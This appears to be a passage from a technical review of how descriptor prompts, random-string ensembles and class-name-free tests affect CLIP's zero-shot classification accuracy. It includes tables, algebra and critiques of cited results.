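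The separate random sets help to explain how descriptors can carry information and still do no better than gibberish. They contain the same kind and number of phrases as the shared random set, but with ViT-B/32 they averaged 56.82%, below the plain prompt, while the shared set averaged 58.16%. When all classes share a phrase, it tends to raise or lower all their scores together, which mostly leaves their ranking unchanged. When each class has its own phrases, some classes happen to get phrases that fit many of the pictures, and CLIP chooses those classes too often. Making the sets five times as large reduces this effect and raises the average to 58.02%.

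DCLIP's lists also differ from class to class, so they run the same risk. Comparing DCLIP with the separate random sets keeps the number of phrases roughly equal and changes only whether the phrases belong to the class. DCLIP is more accurate by 1.7 points with ViT-B/32, 1.6 with ViT-L/14 and 1.5 with ResNet-50. On this reading, the content of the descriptors adds about 1.5 points, but most of that offsets the harm of giving each class different text. Random strings that are the same for every class avoid that harm, so they reach about the same accuracy. Roth and colleagues interpret the tests as further evidence that averaging causes the gain, which is right about the net gain but understates how strongly CLIP reacts to the wrong words.

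Scrambling the words within each class's own list gave an average accuracy of 57.55% with ViT-B/32, 0.2 points above the plain prompt and a point below random strings. The scrambled text keeps the class's vocabulary, so the words don't secure the gain when the phrases are jumbled. The average gain over the plain prompt was larger with the other backbones, at 0.6 points with ViT-L/14 and 1.8 with ResNet-50.

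### Hand-written templates and unusual images

If averaging is all that matters, sensible hand-written templates should work as well as random strings. Roth and colleagues drew 30 templates at random from a list of 80, including "A tattoo of a {class}." and "A {class} in a video game.", so that both methods averaged over the same number of prompts. They also added datasets of flowers, aircraft types and car models, for a total of eleven. With ViT-B/32, average accuracy was 55.01% for the plain prompt, 55.58% for the templates, 56.05% for DCLIP and 56.31% for WaffleCLIP.

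WaffleCLIP scored higher than the templates on nine of the eleven datasets by the printed figures, though the paper's own count is eight. WaffleCLIP's largest leads were on flowers (66.27% against 63.30%) and pets (85.70% against 83.26%). On pets the templates were worse than the plain prompt, which scored 85.06%. So the gain depends on which prompts are averaged, not just on using thirty of them.

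However, the templates may be a weak baseline. Radford and colleagues wrote them for ImageNet, so they may not suit flowers or satellite pictures. Even on ImageNet, the random selection of 30 gained only 0.8 points over the plain prompt, far less than Radford and colleagues got from all 80. With ViT-L/14, WaffleCLIP reached 75.30% on ImageNet, slightly less than Pratt and colleagues measured for all 80 templates and 1.4 points less than their method CuPL. The papers may use different class names, but the 1.4-point gap suggests that matching DCLIP is easier than matching the best language-model descriptions.

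Random strings also did well on images that differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs. With the ViT-B/32 backbone the results were as follows.

| Test set | Plain prompt | DCLIP | WaffleCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 65.97% | 65.12% | 67.31% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.73% | 41.09% | 42.00% |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 29.63% | 29.19% | 31.52% |

WaffleCLIP, unlike DCLIP, gained 1.3 to 1.9 points on each shifted set. Its gibberish descriptors can't name any feature, yet they produced the most consistent gains here. A rise in accuracy on these sets is therefore poor evidence that descriptors direct CLIP to intended features such as the beak or the feet, even though a rule that uses those features should still work when the image style changes.

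### One broad concept

GPT-3 may be more useful for describing a whole dataset than for describing each class. Roth and colleagues gave GPT-3 the list of class names, asked what they have in common, and put the answer into CLIP's prompt, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle." The answers included "bird" for CUB, "land use" for EuroSAT and "breed" for Oxford Pets. For ImageNet and the textures dataset, the answers were too general, such as "object" or "adjective", so the researchers left those prompts unchanged.

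With ViT-B/32, a single prompt of this kind, without any averaging, raised mean accuracy over the eight datasets from 57.34% to 58.96%, compared with 58.56% for DCLIP. On EuroSAT it raised accuracy from 40.78% to 48.86%. DCLIP did better with the other two backbones, scoring 69.14% against 68.32% with ViT-L/14 and 54.77% against 53.80% with ResNet-50. Adding the concept also improved WaffleCLIP, from 58.57% to 59.47% with ViT-B/32 and from 54.20% to 55.24% with ResNet-50. It added less than 0.2 points with ViT-L/14, and the paper suggests that this larger model may already associate each class name with its most common meaning.

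The natural explanation is that the concept clarifies ambiguous names. "Boxer" and "Sphynx" are clearly animals once the prompt mentions a breed, and a label like "industrial" is a vague description of a satellite picture on its own. The researchers checked this by testing each dataset with the concepts of the other four. The results on pets fit the explanation. "Breed" gave 86.73% accuracy, and every other concept did worse than the plain prompt, with "place" the lowest at 79.91%. The dataset's own concept was also the best on Food101 and Places365.

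On EuroSAT, however, "food" gave 47.81%, only a point less than "land use", though no satellite picture in the set shows food. A concept that makes no sense thus gave seven of the eight points gained on this dataset. On birds, "land use" and "food" both did slightly better than "bird". Roth and colleagues point out such cases but leave them for future research. They deserve more weight, because EuroSAT alone accounts for about 60% of the average gain from concepts with ViT-B/32. Without its share, the average would have risen by 0.6 points instead of 1.6.

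Adding a concept to the prompt also helps with mistakes that descriptors introduce. For the aircraft dataset, GPT-3 described the Airbus A300 as a camera with "two lens ports" and "a mode dial", and the Tornado, a military jet, as a "dark, rotating funnel-shaped cloud". DCLIP still beat random strings on this dataset, with 26.94% against 25.66%, presumably because the accurate lists for other aircraft made up for the bad ones. Random strings with the word "aircraft" in the prompt did better than both, at 28.44%.

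### Evidence against a pure noise account

The swapped lists and the pet concepts already show that CLIP uses some of a prompt's content. Roth and colleagues give two more pieces of evidence that language-model descriptors have an effect that random strings don't.

Replacing the plain prompt with DCLIP changed far more predictions than replacing it with WaffleCLIP, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. This was true even on datasets such as EuroSAT and Food101 where DCLIP's accuracy was lower. Two methods with the same average accuracy can therefore affect the classifier quite differently, and comparing only average accuracy would not reveal this.

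But a large number of changed predictions doesn't show that CLIP is using the descriptions correctly. Phrases that differ between classes will shift the ranking more than strings that all classes share, whether or not the phrases are true. The missing control is a count of the predictions that change when descriptor lists are swapped between classes. If these false lists changed as many predictions as the true ones, the larger number of changes would come from having class-specific text, and the meaning of the text would matter only for whether the changes were improvements. The paper describes the effect of the descriptors as "a different form of structured noise ensembling", which fits this interpretation.

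The other piece of evidence is that random strings and GPT-3's descriptors work better together. With ViT-B/32, the researchers report an average of 60.21% when they combine both with the broad concepts, compared with 58.57% for WaffleCLIP alone. That comparison overstates what the descriptors contribute, because half of the difference comes from the concepts. According to the result files that Roth published, adding the descriptors without concepts raises the average by 0.36 points, to 58.93%. When the concepts are already included, adding the descriptors raises it by 0.74 points, from 59.47% to 60.21%, and more than half of that gain again comes from EuroSAT.

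The mixture also beat random strings alone on the other backbones, by 0.6 points with ViT-L/14 and 0.9 with ResNet-50. The comparison is fair because the code keeps the total number of prompts the same and splits it evenly between descriptors and random strings. The mixture beat DCLIP by 0.3 to 0.4 points on every backbone too, but it averaged over more prompts there. DCLIP's descriptors added about as little to the 80 hand-written templates. When a classifier already averages over many prompts, DCLIP's descriptors add roughly a third of a point to a point.

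### Later tests and newer encoders

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, call this finding a "semantic-agnostic ensembling effect", in which the altered prompts act like noisy copies of the original prompt and averaging smooths out their errors. They compare WaffleCLIP with other methods on seven datasets, but their WaffleCLIP figures all match the original paper's to the second decimal. They appear to have copied the figures, so their comparison doesn't count as an independent replication.

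Their figures for DCLIP differ from the original ones. With the same backbone and nearly the same plain baseline, DCLIP gained 0.35 points on ImageNet instead of 1.1, and 6.4 on EuroSAT instead of 2.5. On textures it lost 1.2 points, where Roth and colleagues had found a gain of 0.8. The average gain over the seven datasets was similar, at 1.0 points against 1.3. Results on single datasets evidently depend on details of the implementation, which weakens the argument that class-specific descriptors help on textures.

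Other researchers have treated WaffleCLIP as a method to improve or beat. Liao (2024) builds on the idea that the words need not describe the class. The method adds ordinary words from a list to the prompts one at a time, measures how well CLIP classifies labelled images with each, and chains the best words together. Unlike WaffleCLIP, it needs labelled images. *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (2026) still lists both DCLIP and WaffleCLIP among its zero-shot baselines.

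*MYOPIA* (2026) reports the accuracy of ViT-B/32 with a single descriptive sentence for each class, which keeps the description but removes the averaging. Accuracy fell on three of the four datasets, although one good sentence ought to help if CLIP gains accuracy from the content of descriptions. It went from 89.0% to 86.5% on CIFAR-10, from 69.6% to 66.7% on MSCOCO (photographs of everyday scenes) and from 18.9% to 18.5% on a set of traffic signs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it rose from 21.6% to 32.7%, a large gain that averaging can't explain. Plain CLIP does very badly on MNIST, which suggests that a description may matter most when the class name gives CLIP little to work with.

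All of these results come from the original CLIP models, and image-text models have improved a great deal since 2021. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that its own ViT-B/16 model reaches 78.2% on ImageNet without labelled examples, against 68.3% for the CLIP model of the same type. That improvement is about eight times the average gain from either DCLIP or random strings with ViT-B/32. No one seems to have published the comparison between descriptors, random strings and swapped lists on these newer encoders. The results from CLIP's own backbones don't clearly indicate how it would turn out. From the weakest backbone to the strongest, random strings added 1.7 points with ResNet-50, 1.2 with ViT-B/32 and 1.6 with ViT-L/14.

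## What averaging over descriptors changes inside CLIP

Averaging over descriptors can raise accuracy even when the added text describes nothing. Prompts don't change the image's embedding, so any gain must come from how the averaged class vectors differ from the embeddings of the plain prompts.

### One vector for each class

As before, averaging the scores of a class's $K$ prompts $t_{c,1},\dots,t_{c,K}$ amounts to comparing the image with one class vector,

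$$w_c=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} g(t_{c,k}).$$

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision–Language Model Adaptation*, argue that averaging text embeddings moves the class vector away from the clusters that a class's images form. They average the scores instead, with a learned weight for each prompt. But a weighted average of scores is also the image's inner product with a single vector, so it can't represent the clusters separately either. If their classifier is better, it is for another reason, such as its training on labelled images.

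The length of a class vector depends on how far the class's prompts scatter. If $\bar\rho_c$ is the mean cosine between different prompts of class $c$, then

$$\lVert w_c\rVert^2=\frac1K+\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\bar\rho_c .$$

In an invented example, two classes have five descriptors each, with mean pairwise cosines of 0.9 and 0.8. Their averaged vectors have lengths of 0.96 and 0.92. An image with a cosine of 0.28 to both vectors scores 0.269 for the first class and 0.257 for the second. The second class scores 0.012 lower because its descriptors are more varied, and that difference is enough to change many predictions. Having fewer descriptors also makes the averaged vector longer. At a mean pairwise cosine of 0.8, a class with two descriptors has a vector about 5% longer than a class with ten.

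Rescaling the mean to length one removes this penalty, but DCLIP doesn't do this. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) rescales its average over templates and describes it as a way to obtain the "true" object embedding.

*Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (Liang and Davis, 2025) compared the two rules on the same ChatGPT-written prompts. By the algebra above, the rules differ only in the rescaling.

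| Dataset | Mean of the scores | Rescaled class vector |
|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 91.30% | 91.07% |
| UCF-101 (actions) | 76.79% | 79.76% |
| CUB (bird species) | 66.05% | 65.77% |
| SUN-324 (scenes) | 74.07% | 75.23% |
| ImageNet | 77.19% | 77.46% |

Rescaling helped on three datasets and slightly hurt on two. The lengths of the averaged embeddings may differ more than usual in this study, because ChatGPT compares each class with its neighbours in a hierarchy, so the number of prompts varies from class to class. Still, the three-point difference on UCF-101 is larger than most gains that papers attribute to descriptors. Comparing DCLIP with a rescaled ensemble therefore mixes the effect of the words with the effect of embedding length.

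### Splitting a prompt into parts

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) divides the embedding of a composite phrase into parts. Given every combination of, say, three colours and two objects, the part for "green" is the average embedding of the green phrases minus the average embedding of all the phrases. The parts for the objects are computed the same way. The sum of the parts often approximates the embedding of the whole phrase well, but the approximation fails when the words change each other's meaning, as in "green house".

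The same division works for a class name $c$ followed by a suffix $d$, which can be a descriptor or a random string:

$$g(t_{c,d})=u+a_c+b_d+r_{c,d}.$$

Here $u$ is the average over all classes and all the suffixes one might have used. The class part $a_c$ is the name's average contribution across suffixes, and the descriptor part $b_d$ is the suffix's average contribution across classes. The interaction $r_{c,d}$ is the remainder, specific to this combination of name and suffix.

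If both classes have the same $K$ suffixes, the lead of class $c$ over class $c'$ is

$$f(x)\cdot(w_c-w_{c'})=f(x)\cdot(a_c-a_{c'})+\frac1K\sum_{d} f(x)\cdot(r_{c,d}-r_{c',d}).$$

The descriptor part has cancelled. It cancels even for a single suffix, so if there were no interaction, thirty random strings would give exactly the same predictions as the plain prompt. The whole gain of an ensemble with shared text must therefore come from the interaction. (If one rescales the class vectors, the cancellation is only approximate, because each class has its own length.)

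A plain prompt contains one draw of the interaction for each class, and an ensemble of $K$ prompts contains the average of $K$ draws. If the draws were independent, their average would typically be $1/\sqrt K$ times the size of one draw, or 35% with eight prompts and 18% with thirty. This fits the diminishing returns in WaffleCLIP, where eight strings do nearly as well as thirty. Real draws are probably correlated, since all the strings follow "A photo of a hen, which has", and averaging can't shrink the part the draws share.

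When each class has its own descriptors, one class's lead over another also includes the difference between the average descriptor parts of their scores. This difference accounts for the problem with separate random sets, where some classes happened to get phrases that fit many of the pictures. It also allows a true descriptor to help in a way that a shared string can't, if the descriptor's part of the score is higher for the right images.

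Some direct evidence suggests that real encoders aren't purely additive. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (2025) measures how similar an image is to the template "a photo of a" with no class name. In an additive encoder, this similarity would add the same amount to every class's score, so it couldn't affect the prediction. But in the paper's experiments, the accuracy of CLIP-based models fluctuates with it, at least when they train on a few labelled images.

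### A worked example

The scores in the next table are invented. CLIP has to classify a hen as a hen or a duck, first in a photograph taken in a farmyard and then in one taken beside a pond. Both classes get the same four suffixes, which could be gibberish. The pond adds 0.020 to the duck's score with every suffix and doesn't change the hen's score.

| Prompt | Hen | Duck | Hen's lead in the farmyard | Hen's lead beside the pond |
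|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.270 | 0.274 | −0.004 | −0.024 |
| Suffix 1 | 0.262 | 0.258 | +0.004 | −0.016 |
| Suffix 2 | 0.268 | 0.263 | +0.005 | −0.015 |
| Suffix 3 | 0.259 | 0.257 | +0.002 | −0.018 |
| Suffix 4 | 0.267 | 0.262 | +0.005 | −0.015 |
| Mean of the four suffixes | 0.264 | 0.260 | +0.004 | −0.016 |

In the farmyard example, the plain prompt wrongly gives "duck" and the average correctly gives "hen". The suffixes lower both scores, but they lower the duck's by 0.008 more, which is enough to change the answer. Any one of the four suffixes would have been enough here, because the plain prompt happened to be the one bad wording for this pair of classes. For another pair, the bad wording might be suffix 3. Averaging protects against having picked the bad wording, which nobody can identify without labelled images.

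When the hen is beside the pond, averaging gains the same 0.008, but the hen still scores 0.016 below the duck. The duck scores higher with every suffix, so no average over the suffixes can put the hen ahead.

### What this predicts about misleading cues

The same holds for a bird that moves from a forest to a lake. If $\delta=f(x_{\text{lake}})-f(x_{\text{forest}})$ and both classes share their suffixes, the move changes the lead of "waterbird" over "landbird" by

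$$\delta\cdot(a_W-a_L)+\frac1K\sum_d \delta\cdot(r_{W,d}-r_{L,d}).$$

Averaging shrinks only the second term. The first term depends on what the class names contribute regardless of wording, and the name "waterbird" contains the word "water". Averaging should therefore remove accidental effects of wording but leave a cue tied to the class name.

This argument still needs to be tested by measuring accuracy on the same kind of bird against different backgrounds. A rise in worst-group accuracy alone would not refute it, because averaging can correct the classification of borderline images without reducing the background's influence. For example, if the pond had added only 0.003 to the duck's score, the plain prompt would have been wrong by 0.007 and the average right by 0.001, although the pond had the same influence on both. The prediction is also weaker for descriptors that differ between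 classes. Their descriptor parts don't cancel, and they could either add to the background's influence (for example, if captions that mention webbed feet tend to go with pictures of water) or work against it.

Whether the first term is large also depends on the image encoder. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) treats prompts as fixed linear classifiers and concludes that image embeddings must have a linear, orthogonal structure for these classifiers to recognise an object whatever else is in the picture. If the background's contribution to the embedding were at right angles to the differences between class vectors, it could not change one class's lead over another. Chen and colleagues' plot of pet photographs suggests that CLIP does not fully meet this condition. It contains a small cluster of Saint Bernards, Leonbergers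 and Newfoundlands pictured with water in the background, whereas the embeddings of a network trained on class labels cluster by breed.

### The best descriptor against the mean

If descriptors worked by pointing to visible features, the one that fits an image best should be the most informative. Roth and colleagues therefore scored each class by its highest-scoring descriptor instead of the mean. With the ViT-B/32 backbone, average accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, below the plain prompt's 55.01%. The mean was more accurate on ten of the eleven datasets, and about two thirds of the total drop came from satellite images and scenes. The exception was Oxford Pets, where the best descriptor gave 88.03% and the mean 86.54%.

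Roth and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP can't use the extra meaning is too strong. Taking the maximum score over a class's descriptors rewards chance effects of wording as well as good descriptions. It also favours classes with long lists, which have more chances to score high, and classes with a phrase that fits nearly every picture. Descriptors could therefore carry useful information and still do worse under this rule.

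Comparing prompts with the same templates for every class avoids the problem with unequal lists. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) did this with SigLIP 2 in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*. They used seven hand-written templates and the bare class name, and measured accuracy on ImageNet's validation images.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class name alone | 83.38% |
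| Weakest template ("a origami …") | 79.94% |
| Best template ("itap of a …", short for "I took a picture") | 84.53% |
| Class of the single nearest prompt | 83.87% |
| Average of all eight prompts | 85.09% |

The nearest-prompt rule is the same as taking the maximum, and it scored 1.2 points lower than averaging, close to the loss that Roth and colleagues found. Averaging also beat the best single template, though only by half a point, even with several poor templates included. So the advantage of averaging isn't limited to the 2021 models.

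Volkov and colleagues also calculated that picking the best template for each class, using the labels of the test images, would raise accuracy by five points, to 89.96%. Part of that gain is chance, because the choice and the test use the same images. For the class "polecat", the origami template reached 84% and the next best only 52%, though ImageNet has no origami polecats. Only 32% of the polecat images have the right label. This large interaction between class name and template plainly has nothing to do with the template's meaning.

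*FLOSS* (2025) reports something similar for segmentation, the task of labelling each region of an image. For many classes, certain single templates do better than averaging the templates. These templates are hard to find without labels, and only about half of the method's top four choices for a class did better than the average.

*AutoCLIP* (Metzen, Saranrittichai and Mummadi, 2023) offers an explanation of why the mean is more accurate than the maximum. The paper simulates embeddings for five classes and ten templates. Each text embedding is $(1-\rho)(c_j+p_i)+\rho\,\Psi_{ij}$, where $c_j$ is a random class vector, $p_i$ a random template vector and $\Psi_{ij}$ a random interaction. Each image embedding is a text embedding plus noise. The mean was more accurate when $\rho$ was small, and the maximum was more accurate when $\rho$ was large. Since the mean does better in CLIP, the paper infers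 that CLIP's text encoder keeps class and template largely separate.

The inference is plausible, but the simulation favors the maximum at large $\rho$ because every simulated image lies close to one particular prompt, which need not be true of real photographs. At $\rho=0$, a single template would do almost as well as all ten, so the simulation can match CLIP only if some interaction remains, large enough for averaging over templates to help but too small for the maximum to outperform averaging.

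Metzen and colleagues' own method lies between the two rules, giving more weight to the templates that fit each image better. It beat the plain mean in 840 of 990 comparisons, by 0.45 points on average. The gain was largest for random strings (0.61 points) and smallest for GPT-3's descriptors (0.29), the reverse of what one would expect if the gain came from finding descriptions that are true of the image. But the method gives each template the same weight for every class, so it can't select a phrase that suits only the hen.

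### Noise without words

*LLMs as Visual Explainers* (2023) attributes the benefit of averaging to reduced noise in the embedding of the class name. Roth and colleagues tested whether any kind of variation would do by varying the embedding directly, without text. For each class, they drew 30 random vectors around the embedding of the plain prompt, from a von Mises–Fisher distribution (roughly, a bell curve on the surface of a sphere), and used them in place of the 30 prompts. With very little noise, accuracy equalled that of the plain prompt, and more noise only lowered it.

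They take this as a sign that the variation has to come from the text. Algebraically, noise that is symmetric around the plain prompt averages back to the plain prompt, including any error caused by its wording. If "a photo of a duck" scores 0.004 too high, thirty noisy copies will also score too high on average. Averaging over other wordings helps because their errors are different.

Accuracy collapsed at a concentration of about 10,000, which also makes sense. At that concentration, each noisy copy's score has a standard deviation of about 0.01. After averaging 30 copies for each of two classes, the difference between their scores still has a standard deviation of about 0.0026, more than half the hen's lead in the worked example.

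## Whether the descriptions carry information that CLIP can use

Two kinds of test show more directly than a gain in accuracy whether CLIP uses a description. The first removes the class name and has CLIP classify from the description alone, which measures how much information the description carries by itself. The second keeps the class name but removes the description's content or makes it false, which measures how much the description adds to the name.

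### Classifying without the class name

Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, tested the effect of removing the class name from the prompts. They used the descriptors that Menon and Vondrick had released to classify ImageNet images with CLIP's ResNet-50 backbone. Accuracy was 55.31% with the bare class name and 59.47% with DCLIP's prompts, such as "hen, which has two legs". When they cut each prompt down to its descriptor ("two legs"), accuracy fell to 15.50%. They conclude that the gains from descriptors "cannot be read as attribute-level evidence about the image".

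Earlier studies had found similarly large drops in accuracy. Buettner and Kovashka (2023), in *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models*, tested CLIP on ImageNetV2 with GPT-3's descriptor lists and with single-sentence descriptions in the style of Pratt and colleagues. When they replaced every class name with "an object", accuracy fell by as much as 40.5 points.

Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024), in *Real Classification by Description*, ran the test on six datasets whose classes look alike. A language model described each class both in short phrases about one part each, as in DCLIP, and in freer full sentences. The researchers then replaced the class name with a broader word, so that a rhinoceros auklet became "a bird". The table shows accuracy with the ViT-B/32 backbone.

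| Dataset | Random guessing | Name only | Name and phrases | Phrases, no name | Sentences, no name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) | 0.8% | 54.0% | 55.8% | 2.7% | 16.9% |
| Oxford Pets (37 breeds) | 2.7% | 81.6% | 87.3% | 16.0% | 42.9% |
| Stanford Cars (196 models) | 0.5% | 54.2% | 55.4% | 5.3% | 9.4% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 0.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 3.7% | 15.1% |
| Flowers (102 species) | 1.0% | 58.8% | 64.2% | 6.2% | 21.4% |
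| Food101 (101 dishes) | 1.0% | 62.1% | 67.5% | 25.6% | 55.7% |

The full sentences did better than the short phrases on every dataset, and on food their accuracy was within seven points of the class name's. Descriptions of dishes probably list ingredients, which are visible and often specific to one dish. A better backbone helped much less without the names than with them. On CUB, a ConvNeXt backbone scored 68.3% from the name alone, 17 points more than ViT-B/32, but only 16.6% from the sentences without the name.

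*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that CLIP ViT-B/32, given GPT-3's attributes and no class names, scored 5.42% on car models and 9.80% on flowers, compared with 57.87% and 60.19% with the names. It did better without names on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 100 everyday classes, scoring 30.07% compared with 54.49% with them.

All these scores are well above chance, so the descriptors carry some information that CLIP can use. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so 15.50% is 155 times better. A classifier that always found the right group of six or seven similar classes, and then guessed within the group, would reach about 15%. This is only an illustration, but other results suggest that descriptors separate dissimilar classes, such as a hen and a school bus, better than similar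 ones, such as a hen and another bird. On the 397 animal classes of ImageNet, Yan and colleagues measured 9.13% without names, which is lower than the 15.50% for all 1,000 classes, although they used a stronger backbone and had fewer classes to tell apart.

Descriptions without the class name can still contain words that nearly reveal it, and some of these words don't describe visible features. In Buettner and Kovashka's prompts, the baseball was described as "an object which is a round, stitched ball", and the description of the hockey puck included "used in the sport of ice hockey". Such words make the scores higher than they would be in a test of visible features alone.

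### The strawberry sketches

Gare and colleagues blame the collapse on how people obtain the descriptors. A language model given only the word "strawberry" describes a typical strawberry, which is red and has green leaves. In ImageNet-Sketch, every strawberry is a colourless line drawing. The researchers argue that the word "red" therefore counts against each sketch, so the descriptors mislead CLIP when the images are unusual. When they instead compared a large pool of attributes with the sketches, the best matches for the strawberry included "heart-shaped" and "dotted".

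The example is clear, but the accuracy figures don't support the general claim. If typical descriptions misled CLIP on sketches, accuracy should fall more there with descriptors than with class names. The last column shows how much of its ImageNet accuracy each prompt set keeps.

| Prompts (ResNet-50) | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 55.31% | 31.58% | 57% |
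| Class name with GPT-3's descriptors | 59.47% | 33.75% | 57% |
| GPT-3's descriptors, no name | 15.50% | 9.60% | 62% |
| Five attributes per class chosen with images, same pool, no name | 19.40% | 10.57% | 54% |
| Five attributes per class chosen with images, larger pool, no name | 23.80% | 14.40% | 61% |

GPT-3's descriptors keep slightly more of their accuracy on the sketches than the class names do. Adding them to prompts that contain the names also raises accuracy on the sketches by about two points, though the template "A photo of a" alone gives most of that gain (33.30% accuracy). Colour words probably do little harm on sketches because many classes have them in their lists. If "red" fits a sketched strawberry badly, "yellow" fits a sketched lemon just as badly, so the ranking changes little.

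The accuracy figures for attributes chosen with images don't test the strawberry argument either, because Gare and colleagues chose those attributes on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where strawberries are red, and then reused them on the sketches. The decisive experiment would choose attributes on one set of labelled sketches and measure accuracy on another.

They also computed, from unlabelled images, which attributes fit the sketches better than ImageNet photographs. "Colorless", "gray", "cartoon" and "digital" ranked near the top, and they put the top five into a template, as in "A cartoon photo of a strawberry". Averaging over these templates gave 35.31% accuracy on the sketches, two points more than "A photo of a". Every class gets the same style words, so this gain doesn't show whether descriptions of individual classes help. They also didn't test five arbitrary words as a control.

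CLIP reacts to colour in images. Gare and colleagues searched the web for fruits and vegetables in unusual colours, such as yellow eggplants and blue lemons. Plain CLIP's accuracy over 37 classes fell from 81.02% on standard photographs to 51.25% on these pictures, and it often chose a class that matched the colour, such as lemon for a yellow eggplant. Some of the new pictures are drawings, so colour may not explain the whole drop. Prompts with the attributes they had chosen raised accuracy to 85.63% on the standard photographs and 55.09% on the others. The gap stayed at about 30 points, so the attributes did not make CLIP depend less on colour.

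### Choosing the attributes with images

*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* addresses this problem by using labelled images to choose the attributes that describe each class. It uses CLIP to score every training image against every phrase in a pool, trains a linear classifier to predict the class from these scores, and keeps the five phrases with the largest weights for each class. With the same GPT-3 phrases as before, this method raised accuracy without class names from 15.50% to 19.40%. With a larger pool, built from two collections of visual attributes called VAW and LSA, accuracy was 23.80%.

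So GPT-3's phrases contain better descriptions of many classes than the ones it wrote for those classes. Gare and colleagues also take the result as evidence that CLIP can score attributes without a class name as an anchor. That is reasonable, but the comparison is uneven because only one method used labelled images. Even with the larger pool, CLIP misclassified about three out of four images.

When they removed the limit of five and used 16 images per class, the larger pool reached 45.53%. The same procedure with GPT-3's pool reached only 18.06%, so changing the vocabulary added more than 27 points. This contradicts their conclusion that the selection mechanism, "not the vocabulary, is what makes attributes informative". On the sketches, that procedure scored 7.08%, worse than the 9.60% for GPT-3's original lists.

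Nor does the 45.53% show that CLIP recognises the chosen attributes. Like any weighted average of scores, a class's score here amounts to comparing the image with a single class vector, which in this case the method has fitted to labelled images. With enough phrases to combine, such a vector can point in almost any direction, whatever the phrases mean. The fair comparison is therefore with a linear classifier trained directly on the image embeddings. According to the same paper, that classifier reaches 57.10% with 16 images per class, well above the 45.53%, and 24.46% with one image, against 23.17% for the attributes. (Giving every chosen attribute an equal vote scored almost the same, 45.25%. If every class kept the whole pool, equal votes would make all classes tie, so the information must lie in which attributes each class's list includes.)

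Yan and colleagues showed that the meaning of the phrases has little effect on accuracy once there are many of them. They trained linear classifiers on CLIP's scores for GPT-3's attributes and, for comparison, on its scores for phrases of one to five random English words. The table gives accuracy with ViT-B/32, whose embeddings have 512 dimensions.

| Dataset | 4 nonsense phrases | 4 GPT-3 attributes | 512 nonsense phrases | 512 GPT-3 attributes |
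|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2.42% | 12.98% | 64.79% | 67.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.26% | 60.30% | 92.81% | 93.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.17% | 16.13% | 77.40% | 77.55% |
| Stanford Cars | 5.06% | 13.41% | 75.09% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet animals | 3.78% | 8.81% | 75.12% | 75.75% |

With 512 phrases, as with Feng and colleagues' thousands of prompts, the scores can preserve nearly all the information in the image embedding. The classifier is then using the same embedding in another form, and the phrases only set the directions along which it is measured.

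With four phrases the scores can't preserve everything, so it matters what the phrases measure, and GPT-3's attributes did far better than nonsense phrases. Part of that lead may come from selection, because Yan and colleagues used labelled images to search for the best attributes and appear not to have done so for the nonsense phrases. On birds, eight attributes from the search gave 31.67% accuracy, while eight drawn at random from GPT-3's pool gave 7.02%. The content of the pool also matters, since accuracy with eight attributes was 19.64% when they asked GPT-3 for "useless" visual features instead of useful ones.

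Gare and colleagues ran a similar control on all of ImageNet with 1,024 phrases, matching the number of dimensions in ResNet-50's embedding. A linear classifier reached 73.10% on the image embeddings, 71.05% on scores for real attributes and 65.37% on scores for random strings. The lead of real attributes over random strings grew on most of the shifted test sets, but on ImageNet the random strings still came within eight points of the image embeddings. Applying the same selection procedure to random strings would help to interpret the 45.53%.

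When the class name is restored to the prompt, using images to choose attributes helps little. The top five attributes gave 59.53%, against 59.47% for GPT-3's descriptors. The top hundred gave 60.80%, a gain that Gare and colleagues attribute largely to prompt ensembling. The method helps more when the class names are of little use to CLIP. On iNaturalist, whose classes have scientific names, CLIP scored 3% with the names and 7.25% with attributes chosen using a few images per class.

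### Is a test without names fair?

A defender of descriptors can object that this test is impossible to pass. Hundreds of ImageNet classes have two legs or a small beak, and Gare and colleagues accept that a few attributes shared by many classes "cannot fully separate 1,000 categories". Menon and Vondrick also kept the class name in every prompt on purpose, because how long a "long tail" is depends on the class.

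Classes that share phrases can still be told apart in principle. There are about 75 million ways to pick five phrases from a list of a hundred, so a thousand classes could each have a different set even if every phrase applied to many of them. The low scores could come from vague descriptions or from CLIP's inability to use good ones. One way to find out which is to keep the descriptions fixed and change the model.

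Baron and colleagues trained CLIP further on 4,700 classes from a larger version of ImageNet, excluding every class in the six test datasets and using descriptions that omitted the class names. With ViT-L/14 and the short phrases, accuracy without names rose from 5.6% to 30.0% on flowers, from 3.6% to 16.5% on birds and from 17.1% to 45.6% on pets. The phrases therefore contained much more information than the original CLIP could use. The gain may not have come only from better recognition of parts, because the further training may also have accustomed CLIP to captions without names, and about 90% of the training classes were animals and plants.

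On car models, accuracy rose only from 7.6% to 9.3%, and the descriptions themselves seem to be the problem there. For example, one describes the Acura RL as "a four-door luxury vehicle with a distinct exterior and interior".

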